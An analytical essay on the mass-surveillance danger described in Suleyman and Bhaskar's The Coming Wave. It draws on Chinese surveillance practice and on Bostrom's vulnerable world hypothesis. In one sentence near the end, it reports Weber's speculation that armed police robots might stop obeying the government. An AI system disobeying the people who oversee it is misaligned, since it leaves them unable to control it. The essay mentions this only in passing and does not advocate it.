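# The surveillance-state danger in Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave

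## The book and the dilemma it poses

*The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar (2023), is about what happens to politics when very powerful technologies become cheap. It deals mainly with artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, the design of new organisms and redesign of existing ones. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect both technologies to spread despite any effort to regulate them, and they argue that this spread pushes humanity towards one of two bad outcomes. One is catastrophe, in which a few people or a single accident cause enormous harm through tools that almost anyone can get. The other is surveillance, in which a state or a global system uses AI to watch and control everyone.

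Suleyman writes in the first person, as an industry insider. In 2010 he founded the AI company DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. He later became a vice president at Google, which had bought DeepMind, and then co-founded Inflection AI. Microsoft (2024) announced his appointment as head of a new division, Microsoft AI, the year after the book came out. GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure, elevating former Snap exec* reported that in 2026 the company moved him from its Copilot assistants to its most advanced models. He was still chief executive of Microsoft AI on 7 December 2026, and still named containment among his priorities, when he spoke at the conference that Lichtenberg (2026) covered in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*. His co-author Bhaskar, a writer and publisher based in Britain, was a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind from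 2017 to 2019, according to the two men's summary of *The Coming Wave* for the Next Big Idea Club. Both authors have therefore worked inside the industry they are warning about, and Suleyman concedes in chapter 1 that he is "biased when it comes to the question of whether this matters."

The book has fourteen chapters in four parts. Part I covers how earlier technologies spread, Part II the new technologies, Part III how they will affect the nation-state, and Part IV proposed remedies. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, trace the argument through three of the chapter titles: "Containment Is Not Possible," "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment." They estimate that three-quarters of the text is devoted to showing that containment is not possible. The main discussion of the surveillance side of the dilemma is in chapters 1, 11 and 12.

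### Containment and the state

The glossary defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies." In chapter 3, Suleyman and Bhaskar add that this ability must hold at any stage, from development to deployment. They partly accept the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as an example. Under it, governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but it covered only one specific group of products. They find no case in which a society held back a whole general-purpose technology, and they describe the partial successes as having "only a shaky purchase."

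The definition of containment begins with the verb "monitor," so it includes watching from the start. *The Coming Wave* makes clear in chapter 12 that this watching would fall on people, since controlling a technology requires the ability to control "the people and societies behind it."

Chapter 7 lists four features of the new technologies that make containment hard. Asymmetry means that small actors can do large damage. The book's example is a band of Ukrainian software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers who, soon after Russia invaded in February 2022, fixed small explosives to cheap drones and helped turn back a conventional army. Hyper-evolution means that the technologies improve quickly. Reading a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and well under $1,000 in 2022, so a rule written for one year's technology may fit badly a few years later. Omni-use means that one tool has many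 uses. An AI system that searches for new medicines can also search for poisons. Autonomy means that systems act with little human supervision. Bhaskar and Suleyman propose testing whether an AI can make a million dollars on the internet on its own.

*The Coming Wave* presents the omni-use and autonomy of new technologies as obstacles to controlling them, but both features also help a government that wants to watch its citizens. The face recognition that unlocks a phone can also pick a face out of a crowd, and autonomous software can do the watching that once took large numbers of informers.

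The nation-state will have to be the main actor in containing the wave, and the book describes its position as a "grand bargain." Citizens let the state hold a monopoly on the use of force. In return they expect order and public services, including the benefits of new technology with as few of its harms as possible. They also expect checks and balances to limit the state's power. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 is an example of the bargain failing. American intelligence had built the software tool behind it, somebody stole or leaked the tool, and attackers used it to disable institutions that people counted on the state to protect, including British hospitals.

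Catastrophe and total surveillance each break a different half of this bargain. In a catastrophe the state fails to protect its citizens, while under total surveillance it may protect them but its power no longer has any limits.

### How the dilemma arises

Suleyman bases the dilemma on his observation in chapter 1 that almost every important technology, from the plough to the telephone, has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. If AI and synthetic biology follow the same course, tools that only states and large companies can afford today will reach almost everyone, including people who mean harm.

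Suleyman worries about AI-driven cyberattacks, automated wars, and engineered pandemics, each of which is improbable but would be terrible. His most vivid case comes from a seminar he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor pointed out that a machine for making DNA to order cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fitted on a garage bench, and concluded that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people." Others in the room objected that the diseases were surely difficult to create, or that someone could surely lock down the databases or secure the hardware. Suleyman attributes these replies to what he calls pessimism aversion, a reluctance to face dark prospects. That may be a fair account of the mood in the room, but it does not answer the objections. A couple of them are proposals for containment, and Suleyman himself calls for screening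 all DNA synthesis near the end of the book.

Suleyman predicts that some countries will respond to such risks with "a form of technologically charged authoritarianism" meant to slow the spread of dangerous tools, which will require a great deal of surveillance. The world could then drift towards constant surveillance of everyone, justified by the need to prevent the worst, though he presents this global outcome only as a possibility.

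Suleyman expects people to try to stop development of the technologies through bans, boycotts and moratoriums, but he doubts that these will hold, because no state or company is likely to give up something of such strategic and commercial value on its own. He thinks even a ban that held would be dangerous, since societies that stagnate technologically tend to become unstable and collapse. In chapter 12 he projects that the world's population will start to fall within the next century, that demand for lithium, cobalt and graphite will rise by 500 percent by 2030, and that merely standing still would probably require productivity to double or triple. He acknowledges that some readers might count stagnation as a third pole and call the problem a trilemma. The glossary instead includes stagnation in the dilemma, where the term covers the effects of new technologies "and even their absence."

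The remaining option is the narrow path, a balance between openness and closure. Suleyman thinks the chances of keeping to it fall with time, because the tools get cheaper, stronger and more common while the risks accumulate. In terms of surveillance, the more people who could do great harm, the more people a government would have to watch to stop them. His timetable has not changed much since he wrote the book. In 2023 he expected AI to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. At the end of 2026, Lichtenberg reports, Suleyman expected models to exceed human performance on many, if not most, digital office tasks in 2027 or, at the latest, 2028.

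Chapter 1 of *The Coming Wave* concludes that powerful technology will sooner or later lead humanity to either catastrophe or dystopia. The glossary instead describes a "growing likelihood" of outcomes that are "catastrophic and/or dystopian," which means both can occur together. This matters for anyone tempted to accept surveillance in exchange for safety, because they might get the surveillance without the safety. A catastrophe could come first and lead to surveillance, or it could start inside a strong state. The book itself mentions that the SARS virus escaped four times from the same laboratory in Beijing.

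The Coming Wave says flatly in chapter 9 that neither failing nor authoritarian states can contain the wave, which is in some tension with its claim in chapter 12 that the most secure methods of containment lead towards an authoritarian order. Perhaps the point is that a dictatorship could keep dangerous tools from its own citizens but still lose control of its laboratories, or of its race with other states. If so, surveillance would deal with the lone attacker but leave much of the risk of catastrophe in place.

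### The panopticon, old and new

The book calls the surveillance extreme of its dilemma a "high-tech panopticon," a system that uses sensors and AI to watch a whole population continuously. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the original panopticon, a prison, in 1786. Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, explains that the governor would be able to light up and inspect the surrounding cells from a central watchtower while staying out of sight. Prisoners who knew that he might be looking at any moment would obey the rules of their own accord, so in principle the prison would need no guards.

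Bentham's plan to use fewer guards relied on a bluff, since one guard cannot look into every cell at once. AI removes the need to bluff because software can recognise faces and read number plates and messages across a whole country at the same time, without tiring. *The Coming Wave* imagines "territory-spanning systems of surveillance and control, reacting in real-time" in chapter 11, part of which Scroll.in reprinted as *A new book shows how the Covid-19 pandemic exacerbated digital surveillance*.

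Their version also adds prediction and steering to surveillance. A system with enough records of where people go, what they buy and whom they talk to can estimate what they will do next, so the authorities can act before anyone has broken a rule. It can also push people towards the behaviour the authorities want, openly or by adjusting what they see. In *The Machine Age*, Skidelsky (2024) raises a similar worry about existing digital systems, which platforms and governments use both to collect data about people's habits and to direct the flow of communications to them. Such steering is harder to resist than Bentham's tower, which worked only if the prisoner knew about it, because a government can adjust a person's news feed without their knowledge.

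### Two routes to the surveillance pole

The book gives two reasons why governments would build such a system, and it tends to run them together.

The argument from state ambition is in chapter 11. Rulers want to stay in power and will use whatever helps them do so. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century tried to manage everything, down to the number of films and the size of the wheat harvest. They failed partly because society was never fully "legible" to them, meaning that they could not record and sort people's lives in enough detail. AI may remove that limit, and the book's main example of a state already trying is China. The argument requires rulers who want control, institutions too weak to refuse them, and machines that work about as well as the book predicts. It does not require an engineered virus or other catastrophe.

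The argument from prevention, in chapters 1 and 12, can start with a well-meaning government. Dangerous tools spread, and to stop their misuse, the government must know what people are doing with them. After a disaster or a run of smaller failures, frightened citizens demand more control. Each increase in control weakens the checks and balances that might have prevented the next, and *The Coming Wave* suggests that by then dystopia may "feel like a relief" to some people. The argument depends on catastrophe being likely enough to frighten people, and on governments believing that nothing milder than mass surveillance would prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related case in 2019, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis.

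Different facts would defeat the two arguments. If screening DNA orders and making vaccines faster were enough to prevent engineered pandemics, and similar measures worked for the other threats, the safety case for watching everyone would fail, but a dictator would still want mass surveillance. Even if courts and elections kept ambitious rulers in check, a parliament could lawfully vote for mass surveillance by a large majority in the month after an attack.

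In practice the two motives will often mix, since a ruler who already wanted more surveillance can use fear of catastrophe as a pretext. The book's wording makes the motives easy to confuse. Chapter 11, which is about governments that want to dominate their people, describes states using the new tools to "tighten their grip on power." Chapter 12, which is largely about governments that want to keep their people alive, uses nearly the same phrase, calling "a tightening of the grip on power" the "inevitable reaction" when lives are at stake.

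## How AI could give a state lasting control, and what China shows

The argument from state ambition is that twentieth-century totalitarian governments fell partly because their societies were never fully legible to them, and that AI could remove this limit. The argument depends on three premises: that AI makes people's lives legible to the state, that a single authority will combine the resulting records, and that a government with the combined records can keep control indefinitely. China is the best test of these premises because its government has gone further with surveillance than any other.

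The historical claim covers two different failures. Soviet planners could not run an economy well, and the secret police could not keep track of everybody. Cameras and face recognition help the police but do little to help planners manage an economy. Almost all of the book's evidence on China is about policing.

### Making people legible

In the passage that Scroll.in reprinted, the book describes an ordinary day in a city like London. A smart speaker wakes a woman whose watch has logged her sleep and heart rate. Her phone tracks where she goes and what she types, and street cameras film her hundreds of times. The office door records when she arrives, software on her computer follows her eye movements, and the supermarket's loyalty scheme lists what she buys for dinner. All of this already happens, and "the only step left" is to combine the databases.

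The imagined city has at least one camera for every ten people. The Spectator Australia put London's total at more than 60 cameras per 1,000 people, or roughly one for every sixteen, which is lower but not by enough to matter much. A bigger difficulty is that private companies own most of the records in the story, usually a different company for each, so a British government would have to buy the data or pass laws to get it. The government can move faster with police cameras. Naked Capitalism's *UK Home Secretary's Surprisingly Candid Admission About Real Reason for AI Surveillance* (2026) quotes a report in *The Telegraph* that the home secretary plans to roll out live facial recognition nationwide.

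The Chinese state has fewer legal obstacles. A 2017 law compels every Chinese company to cooperate with the intelligence services (Weber, 2025, *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*). Suleyman and Bhaskar describe Sharp Eyes, a government programme that aimed to extend face recognition to 100 percent of public space. Its name comes from Mao's remark that "the people have sharp eyes" when they watch their neighbours. SenseTime, which sells the technology, built its business on a database of more than two billion faces. Suleyman and Bhaskar estimate that China has about half of the world's billion surveillance cameras, some of them in hotels and karaoke lounges. They also cite a *New York Times* investigation in which police in Fujian province estimated that they had 2.5 billion facial images.

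*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) gives a newer figure of 700 million cameras, one for every two citizens. If both counts are right, China added about 200 million cameras within a few years, though neither count separates cameras that recognise faces from those that only record. Fujian has about 40 million people, so its 2.5 billion images come to around sixty per resident. That probably reflects how often cameras caught the same people more than how many people the police could identify.

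A better test is whether the police can find someone who is trying to hide. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against COVID-19 lockdowns. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the authorities tracked down even protesters who had covered their faces and had no previous contact with the police. Officers visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* describes procurement documents for software that picks out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in public spaces and triggers a "Uyghur alarm" when one leaves an approved area.

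East Germany needed many people to do this kind of work. Weber puts its secret police at one officer for every 166 citizens, or one agent for every 6.5 if the count includes informers and part-time spies. They still gathered more information than their analysts could read. China had slightly less than one uniformed police officer per 700 people a decade ago, but comparing the two figures overstates how far technology has replaced people, because the Chinese figure leaves out informers. Minxin Pei, a political scientist whom Weber quotes, believes that millions of informers and spies have done more than cameras or AI to suppress dissent.

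So the premise about legibility is fairly well supported for who people are and where they go, but much less so for what they think.

### Joining the records

China's surveillance is less integrated than Suleyman and Bhaskar suggest when they call the country the "preeminent example" of a single, integrated system. Chinese cities and provinces bought their equipment from different companies, and Weber reports that police software often does not work with other services in the same city. The government has spent about fifteen years trying to connect these systems, first within cities and now across provinces. One regional scheme covers Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei province, with around 109 million people, and another covers Shanghai and two neighbouring provinces, with 174 million. Together they let officials monitor just over a fifth of the population on two screens, but information from Tibet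 still has to pass through layers of bureaucrats to reach Beijing.

Much of the joining happens in "city brains," platforms that collect a city's data so that officials can act on it. Ryan and colleagues studied the one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. It launched in 2018 and tracks 150 "vital signs," from emergency calls to waste disposal violations. Western media reported in 2021 that it drew on at least 290,000 cameras. Smaller platforms for towns and neighbourhoods feed into it. When the town of Zhangjiang sought a supplier for its platform in 2023, it asked for software that could spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. A city that buys such a system to manage traffic therefore gets much of what it needs to watch for protests.

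At least at first, the Pudong system was less closely linked to the police than its number of cameras suggests. A Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that it shared just over 8,000 video channels with them. Police links elsewhere seem to work quickly. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that the Hangzhou system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

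Language models have begun to make the joined records easier to search. An officer can ask for a person in a green hoodie, for example, and Weber expects the newest models to be able to search hundreds of thousands of cameras. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to its city brain, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. However, Ryan and colleagues judge these uses to be at an early stage. Much of their evidence comes from tenders and official publicity, which show what an agency wants to buy or wants people to believe, so actual use may lag behind.

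Software may soon act on the records as well as search them. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a system for cities in which one AI program directs others, and chose the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan to try it. Weber imagines how the police could use such a system after a protest. It would identify everyone who took part, bar them from public transport for two days and message their friends to discredit them. An official would step in only if something unusual came up.

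A cruder version has already happened. During the pandemic, a phone app gave people a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could stop them travelling. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts how officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to keep them from travelling to a protest. The officials needed only one database with the power to stop people moving, not advanced AI or a complete record of anyone's life.

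There is also a political reason to doubt that a single authority will hold all the data. Pei argues that the Communist Party keeps several rival security agencies so that each can check the others. Whoever ran a fully joined system would have so much power that a dictator might fear them more than any dissident. Weber thinks the Party leadership can get around this by taking camera and sensor data directly, alongside the reports from its agencies. That would help the leaders see for themselves, but they would still depend on the engineers who ran the system.

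### Selling surveillance abroad

China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. In 2019 the analysts Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole doubted that its model would spread widely, concluding that the equipment would cost too much for most governments to import at scale. Weber replies that even Zimbabwe and Uganda have found the money, and that Chinese suppliers offer free trials and subsidised prices, with state loans for some buyers; Ecuador paid for its equipment in oil.

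Another doubt is whether other governments have police organisation like China's. Some plainly do. Iran's Basij, a paramilitary force, had an estimated one million members in 2022. In weaker states, the companies selling surveillance technology provide training and sometimes more. In Zambia, engineers from the Chinese company Huawei helped local officials get into the phones of opposition politicians after the officials had failed on their own. Such targeted spying is far from a high-tech panopticon, but it may be all that an insecure government wants.

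Western companies can supply mass surveillance too. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* jointly reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The next month Microsoft, where Suleyman was running the AI division, said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. The unit could rent the storage it needed to watch a whole population, so such surveillance is easier to start than the book's picture of a vast state programme suggests. But Microsoft was also able to withdraw services after journalists exposed the arrangement, while a Chinese supplier would find it much harder to refuse the Chinese state.

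### Whether surveillance keeps a government in power

The best evidence that surveillance AI strengthens a regime comes from *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues. It compares 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. A standard deviation is a unit based on how much a quantity normally varies.

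It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look useless. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police do not control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a protest happens nearby as well. The economists estimated how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest, then checked whether the increase was smaller where police already had AI.

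Police AI weakened the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest. With an average stock of police AI, one standard deviation of such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation of AI reduced this effect by about 0.23, or roughly a quarter. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half, though cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies also made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that the calmer places simply had more modern governments.

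A reduction of a quarter would help the police, but it is far from permanent rule. The estimate is also rather uncertain, since it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in two of the four versions of the calculation. Beraja and colleagues caution that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI. Their data stop in 2020, two years before what were probably the country's largest protests since 1989.

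Their other main finding gives more support to the idea of lasting control. Companies that won security contracts after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The state's spending on repression paid for better technology, some of it for ordinary commercial customers, and the state could then buy the improved tools. Autocracies have often struggled to innovate because entrepreneurs fear that the ruler will take what they build, but entrepreneurs in this industry value the ruler as a customer.

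#### Bad data

People who fear their government hide what they think, and this may spoil the data its AI learns from. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested this idea on ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media service, using a real company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. Users had censored themselves for so long that their posts contained few examples of what angry people might write in a crisis. AI trained on those posts was poor at spotting such writing, and adding more Weibo posts barely helped.

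Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, helped a good deal. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) likewise argues that data from democracies can improve the AI that autocracies use for repression. This weakens the objection, at least while some countries stay free, but a surveillance system that covered the whole world would have no freely written posts to draw on.

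Officials also distort information, because they manipulate any statistic that affects their careers. The best reply is Weber's observation that cameras have no careers to advance. If video goes straight to Beijing, a local official cannot play down a riot. The police also do not need to know what a protester believes if they can find out where she was. This reply is weaker once a system starts to make decisions, because somebody still has to set the rules, and local officials in Henan bent them.

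Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the state already knows, but they doubt that it can pick out unknown dissidents from a whole population. Suppose that ten people in a million are real threats and that the software classifies each person correctly 99 percent of the time. It will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they claim that no amount of computing power can change this. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the false alarms would drop to about 100, few enough for officers to check by hand. A ruler might also tolerate many mistakes if the penalty were a cancelled train ticket rather than prison.

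Their point about how people respond is stronger. Citizens invent new slang or leave their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's behaviour gradually loses accuracy. People the system wrongly punishes get angry, and some of that anger contributed to the 2022 protests.

#### Failing governments

Even accurate surveillance may not save a government that fails its people in other ways. If the Chinese Communist Party stops delivering prosperity, Weber argues, "all the robots, drones, and cameras in the world" will not contain the unrest. He also describes a case in which the authorities had plenty of information but still misjudged what was happening. In 2024, tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometres overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, partly to eat dumplings there. The authorities watched and allowed the rides for weeks, then panicked and shut them down when bicycles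 clogged the highway.

East Germany also suggests that surveillance does not guarantee lasting control, since it fell despite having watched its citizens more closely than almost any state before it. But Weber cites research showing that governments that use digital repression last longer than those that do not. That is only a correlation, and the reason may be that stronger governments can afford more surveillance.

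Iran is a grimmer and more recent test. Its government had installed AI cameras to find women who broke the dress code, but the cameras did not prevent an uprising. In January 2026, Anastasopoulos and Lian write, millions of people took to the streets across all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, so it still depended on armed men who were willing to shoot. The death toll may have passed thirty thousand.

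That dependence has always limited dictators, because soldiers and police officers can refuse. Weber's own account of robots is therefore the strongest reply to his scepticism. Police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid patrol robot in March 2025 as part of a network that includes drones and driverless vehicles, though Chinese robots could not yet arrest anyone when he wrote. If machines could one day arrest and shoot people, a government could lose the support of nearly everyone, including its own police, and still stay in power. Weber adds that such machines might also stop obeying the government, which gives a cautious ruler a reason to keep humans in charge. Lasting control of the kind the book fears seems to depend more on whether obedient machines can replace soldiers and police than on the number of cameras.

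### Tools that break states apart

In Chapter 11, Suleyman and Bhaskar also expect the same technologies to have the opposite effect, helping groups break away from states in a process they call "Hezbollahization." Hezbollah is a Lebanese militia and political party that also provides public services, so it works as a state within a state. Cheap solar power, AI tutors and automated manufacturing could let many more groups do the same. Suleyman and Bhaskar call the resulting patchwork of small, overlapping powers "turbo-balkanization."

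The Coming Wave predicts that power will concentrate and splinter at the same time. Both could happen, but the prediction is hard to prove wrong unless it specifies where each will occur. Most likely, strong states will tighten their hold while weak ones lose territory and authority. The argument from state ambition would then apply mainly to countries that already have capable police and a ruling party able to direct them. People in a breakaway territory could still be under surveillance, since a militia that governs a few towns can also buy cameras and has far fewer people to watch.

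## Mass surveillance as a way to prevent catastrophe

In chapter 12, Suleyman and Bhaskar describe how fear of catastrophe could lead a fairly decent government to build much the same system of mass surveillance as a dictator would.

Suleyman and Bhaskar begin with past disasters. The Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth killed up to 30 percent of the world's population. The First World War killed about 1 percent and the Second about 3 percent. Suleyman and Bhaskar think an engineered pandemic is now more possible than ever, and they worry about who might start one. *The Coming Wave* mentions two attackers who wanted to do far more damage than their tools allowed. Ted Kaczynski, an American, killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995, and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

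Once people like these can afford the tools, a government that wants to control the tools has to control people as well. Citizens of a free country will probably resist this while catastrophe seems remote. After a catastrophe, or once nobody can ignore the possibility of one, "the terms of debate will change." People will ask how much control it would take to stop an engineered pandemic, and how far their government may interfere in other countries to stop one. Governments will then restrict freedom to gain security.

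The prediction of mass surveillance could come true through little more than fear, because people can demand surveillance even if they exaggerate the threat or the surveillance does not work. Justifying it would also require showing that the danger is real, that watching everyone would stop it, and that nothing milder would. Suleyman and Bhaskar predict mass surveillance but regard it as a dystopia.

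Suleyman and Bhaskar describe that outcome with a word from Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology. Mumford's "megamachine" is a social system that combines with technology to form "a uniform, all-enveloping structure" serving impersonal organisations. His earliest example was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids, in which people were the machine's parts. Suleyman and Bhaskar suggest that humanity might unleash one megamachine to prevent others, using the new technologies to contain those same technologies. However, the state would have to keep the powerful AI that it denied to everyone else, and it is hard to see who could then shut the megamachine down.

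### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom comes closer to justifying mass surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

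Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have banned glass, seized batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one law and order collapse.

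Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries cannot reliably cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom doubts that anyone could change human motives enough to matter, so the remaining ways to leave the condition are much stronger policing and global governance. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

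Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population or cuts global GDP by more than half for over a decade. Of the disasters that Suleyman and Bhaskar list, only the plagues would meet this definition. Governments have expanded surveillance after far smaller shocks, so the book's prediction could come true even if no one ever invents a black-ball technology.

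#### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a device he ironically calls the "freedom tag." Everyone wears one around their neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software alerts a "freedom officer," who can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers.

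Bostrom does not estimate what this would cost, but he says that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global GDP. Covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.1 trillion at that price. This was slightly more than 1 percent of GDP at market exchange rates, and less than 1 percent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Governments spent well over that amount on their armed forces that year. Bostrom thinks the tags might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

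Bostrom called this arrangement the "High-tech Panopticon" in 2019, four years before Suleyman and Bhaskar used the phrase. They put it in quotation marks in chapter 11 but name the novelists Yevgeny Zamyatin and George Orwell beside it, not Bostrom. The select bibliography in *The Coming Wave* lists two books that Bostrom wrote or co-edited but not the 2019 paper. The endnotes may still credit the paper, because the bibliography is selective. It also omits *The Myth of the Machine*, in which Mumford developed the idea of the megamachine.

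#### A cure or a second disease

Suleyman and Bhaskar treat mass surveillance as one of two disasters to avoid, while Bostrom treats it as a possible remedy with grave side effects. He claims only a "pro tanto" reason for it, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he says its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Readers easily miss the qualification. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described his plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote, and its author admitted to sloppy wording after a reader objected.

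They also differ about timing. In the book's account, governments turn to surveillance after a disaster or a series of smaller failures. Bostrom points out that this could be too late. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon the next, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism," a system that a future ruler would only need to switch on. As a safeguard, he suggests designing it to operate only with the consent of several independent parties. He adds that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

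That last point has some force, but the safeguards would have to survive the panic that the system exists to handle. Citizens frightened enough to demand that the government turn on the system may also demand that it do so without waiting for everyone's consent.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

A catastrophe that is unlikely in any given year can be much more likely over a lifetime. If the chance is 1 percent each year, the chance of getting through fifty years safely is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 61 percent. That leaves about a 39 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

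The 1 percent is an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure. A chance of 0.1 percent a year would give only about 5 percent over fifty years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. But people may become more careful after near misses, while Suleyman and Bhaskar expect the danger to grow as tools become cheaper. If the risk starts at 1 percent, the fifty-year total is about 17 percent if the risk falls by a twentieth each year and about 88 percent if it rises by a twentieth each year.

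The calculation supports taking small risks seriously, but whether it also supports surveillance depends on how much of the risk surveillance would remove.

### Whether watching everyone would work

If one person in a million were plotting mass murder, a population of one billion would include 1,000 plotters. Bostrom thinks the share of people whom no punishment would deter is plausibly higher than one in a million. Software that caught 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about a million innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

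Anastasopoulos and Lian used the same kind of arithmetic to doubt that AI can find unknown dissidents. But a dictator can tolerate missing a few dissidents, whereas a government trying to prevent an engineered pandemic fails if even one of the ten plotters it missed succeeds.

The false alarms may be the easier problem, because AI can make follow-up checks cheap. If a second check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it will leave about 1,000 innocent people and 980 plotters under suspicion, so about half of the suspects will be guilty. A third check would clear all but about one of the innocent people, but it would leave only 970 plotters, so the three checks together would miss 30 of the original 1,000.

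Even human officers could handle the first million alarms, since at an hour each the work would occupy about 550 of them full-time for a year. But if the software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of people every day, checking the alarms would take around 200,000 full-time officers.

In practice the mistakes would be correlated. A virologist with honest reasons for ordering DNA may look suspicious to every program that examines the same records, and a plotter who has learned to look ordinary may fool them all. The 99 percent figure would also be impossible to measure properly. Hardly anyone has ever prepared an engineered pandemic, so there are few real cases on which to train or test a detector.

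The harm from false alarms also depends on what follows them. In Bostrom's scenario, an officer may only ask for a better view, which takes a minute of an innocent person's time. But he thinks that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the example, jailing people on the first alarm would mean jailing about a thousand innocent people for every real plotter.

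#### Dangers that watching citizens would miss

Some catastrophes would be accidents, with no plotter for surveillance to find. In chapter 10, Suleyman and Bhaskar describe how a leaking pipe at the Pirbright Institute, a British laboratory complex with the highest level of biological security, caused a foot-and-mouth outbreak in 2007 that cost £147 million. Inspecting the pipes would have done more to prevent that outbreak than mass surveillance.

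States can also cause catastrophes. Bostrom considers a weapon that gives a large advantage to whichever country strikes first, and finds it unclear how surveillance at home would help. Surveillance could even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

Bostrom's paper also contains one of the strongest objections to the surveillance system it describes, which is that the state might turn on its citizens. Today, a ruler who killed much of the population would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. Bostrom notes that AI police and robot workers could weaken both restraints.

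Surveillance also creates a risk of its own, which accumulates over fifty years in the same way. Suppose that surveillance halves the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but brings a 0.5 percent yearly risk that a tyrant captures the system. The chance of at least one of the two disasters over fifty years is still about 39 percent. Whether surveillance is worthwhile then depends on which disaster is worse. A surveillance tyranny might kill fewer people than a pandemic, but it could be much harder to end.

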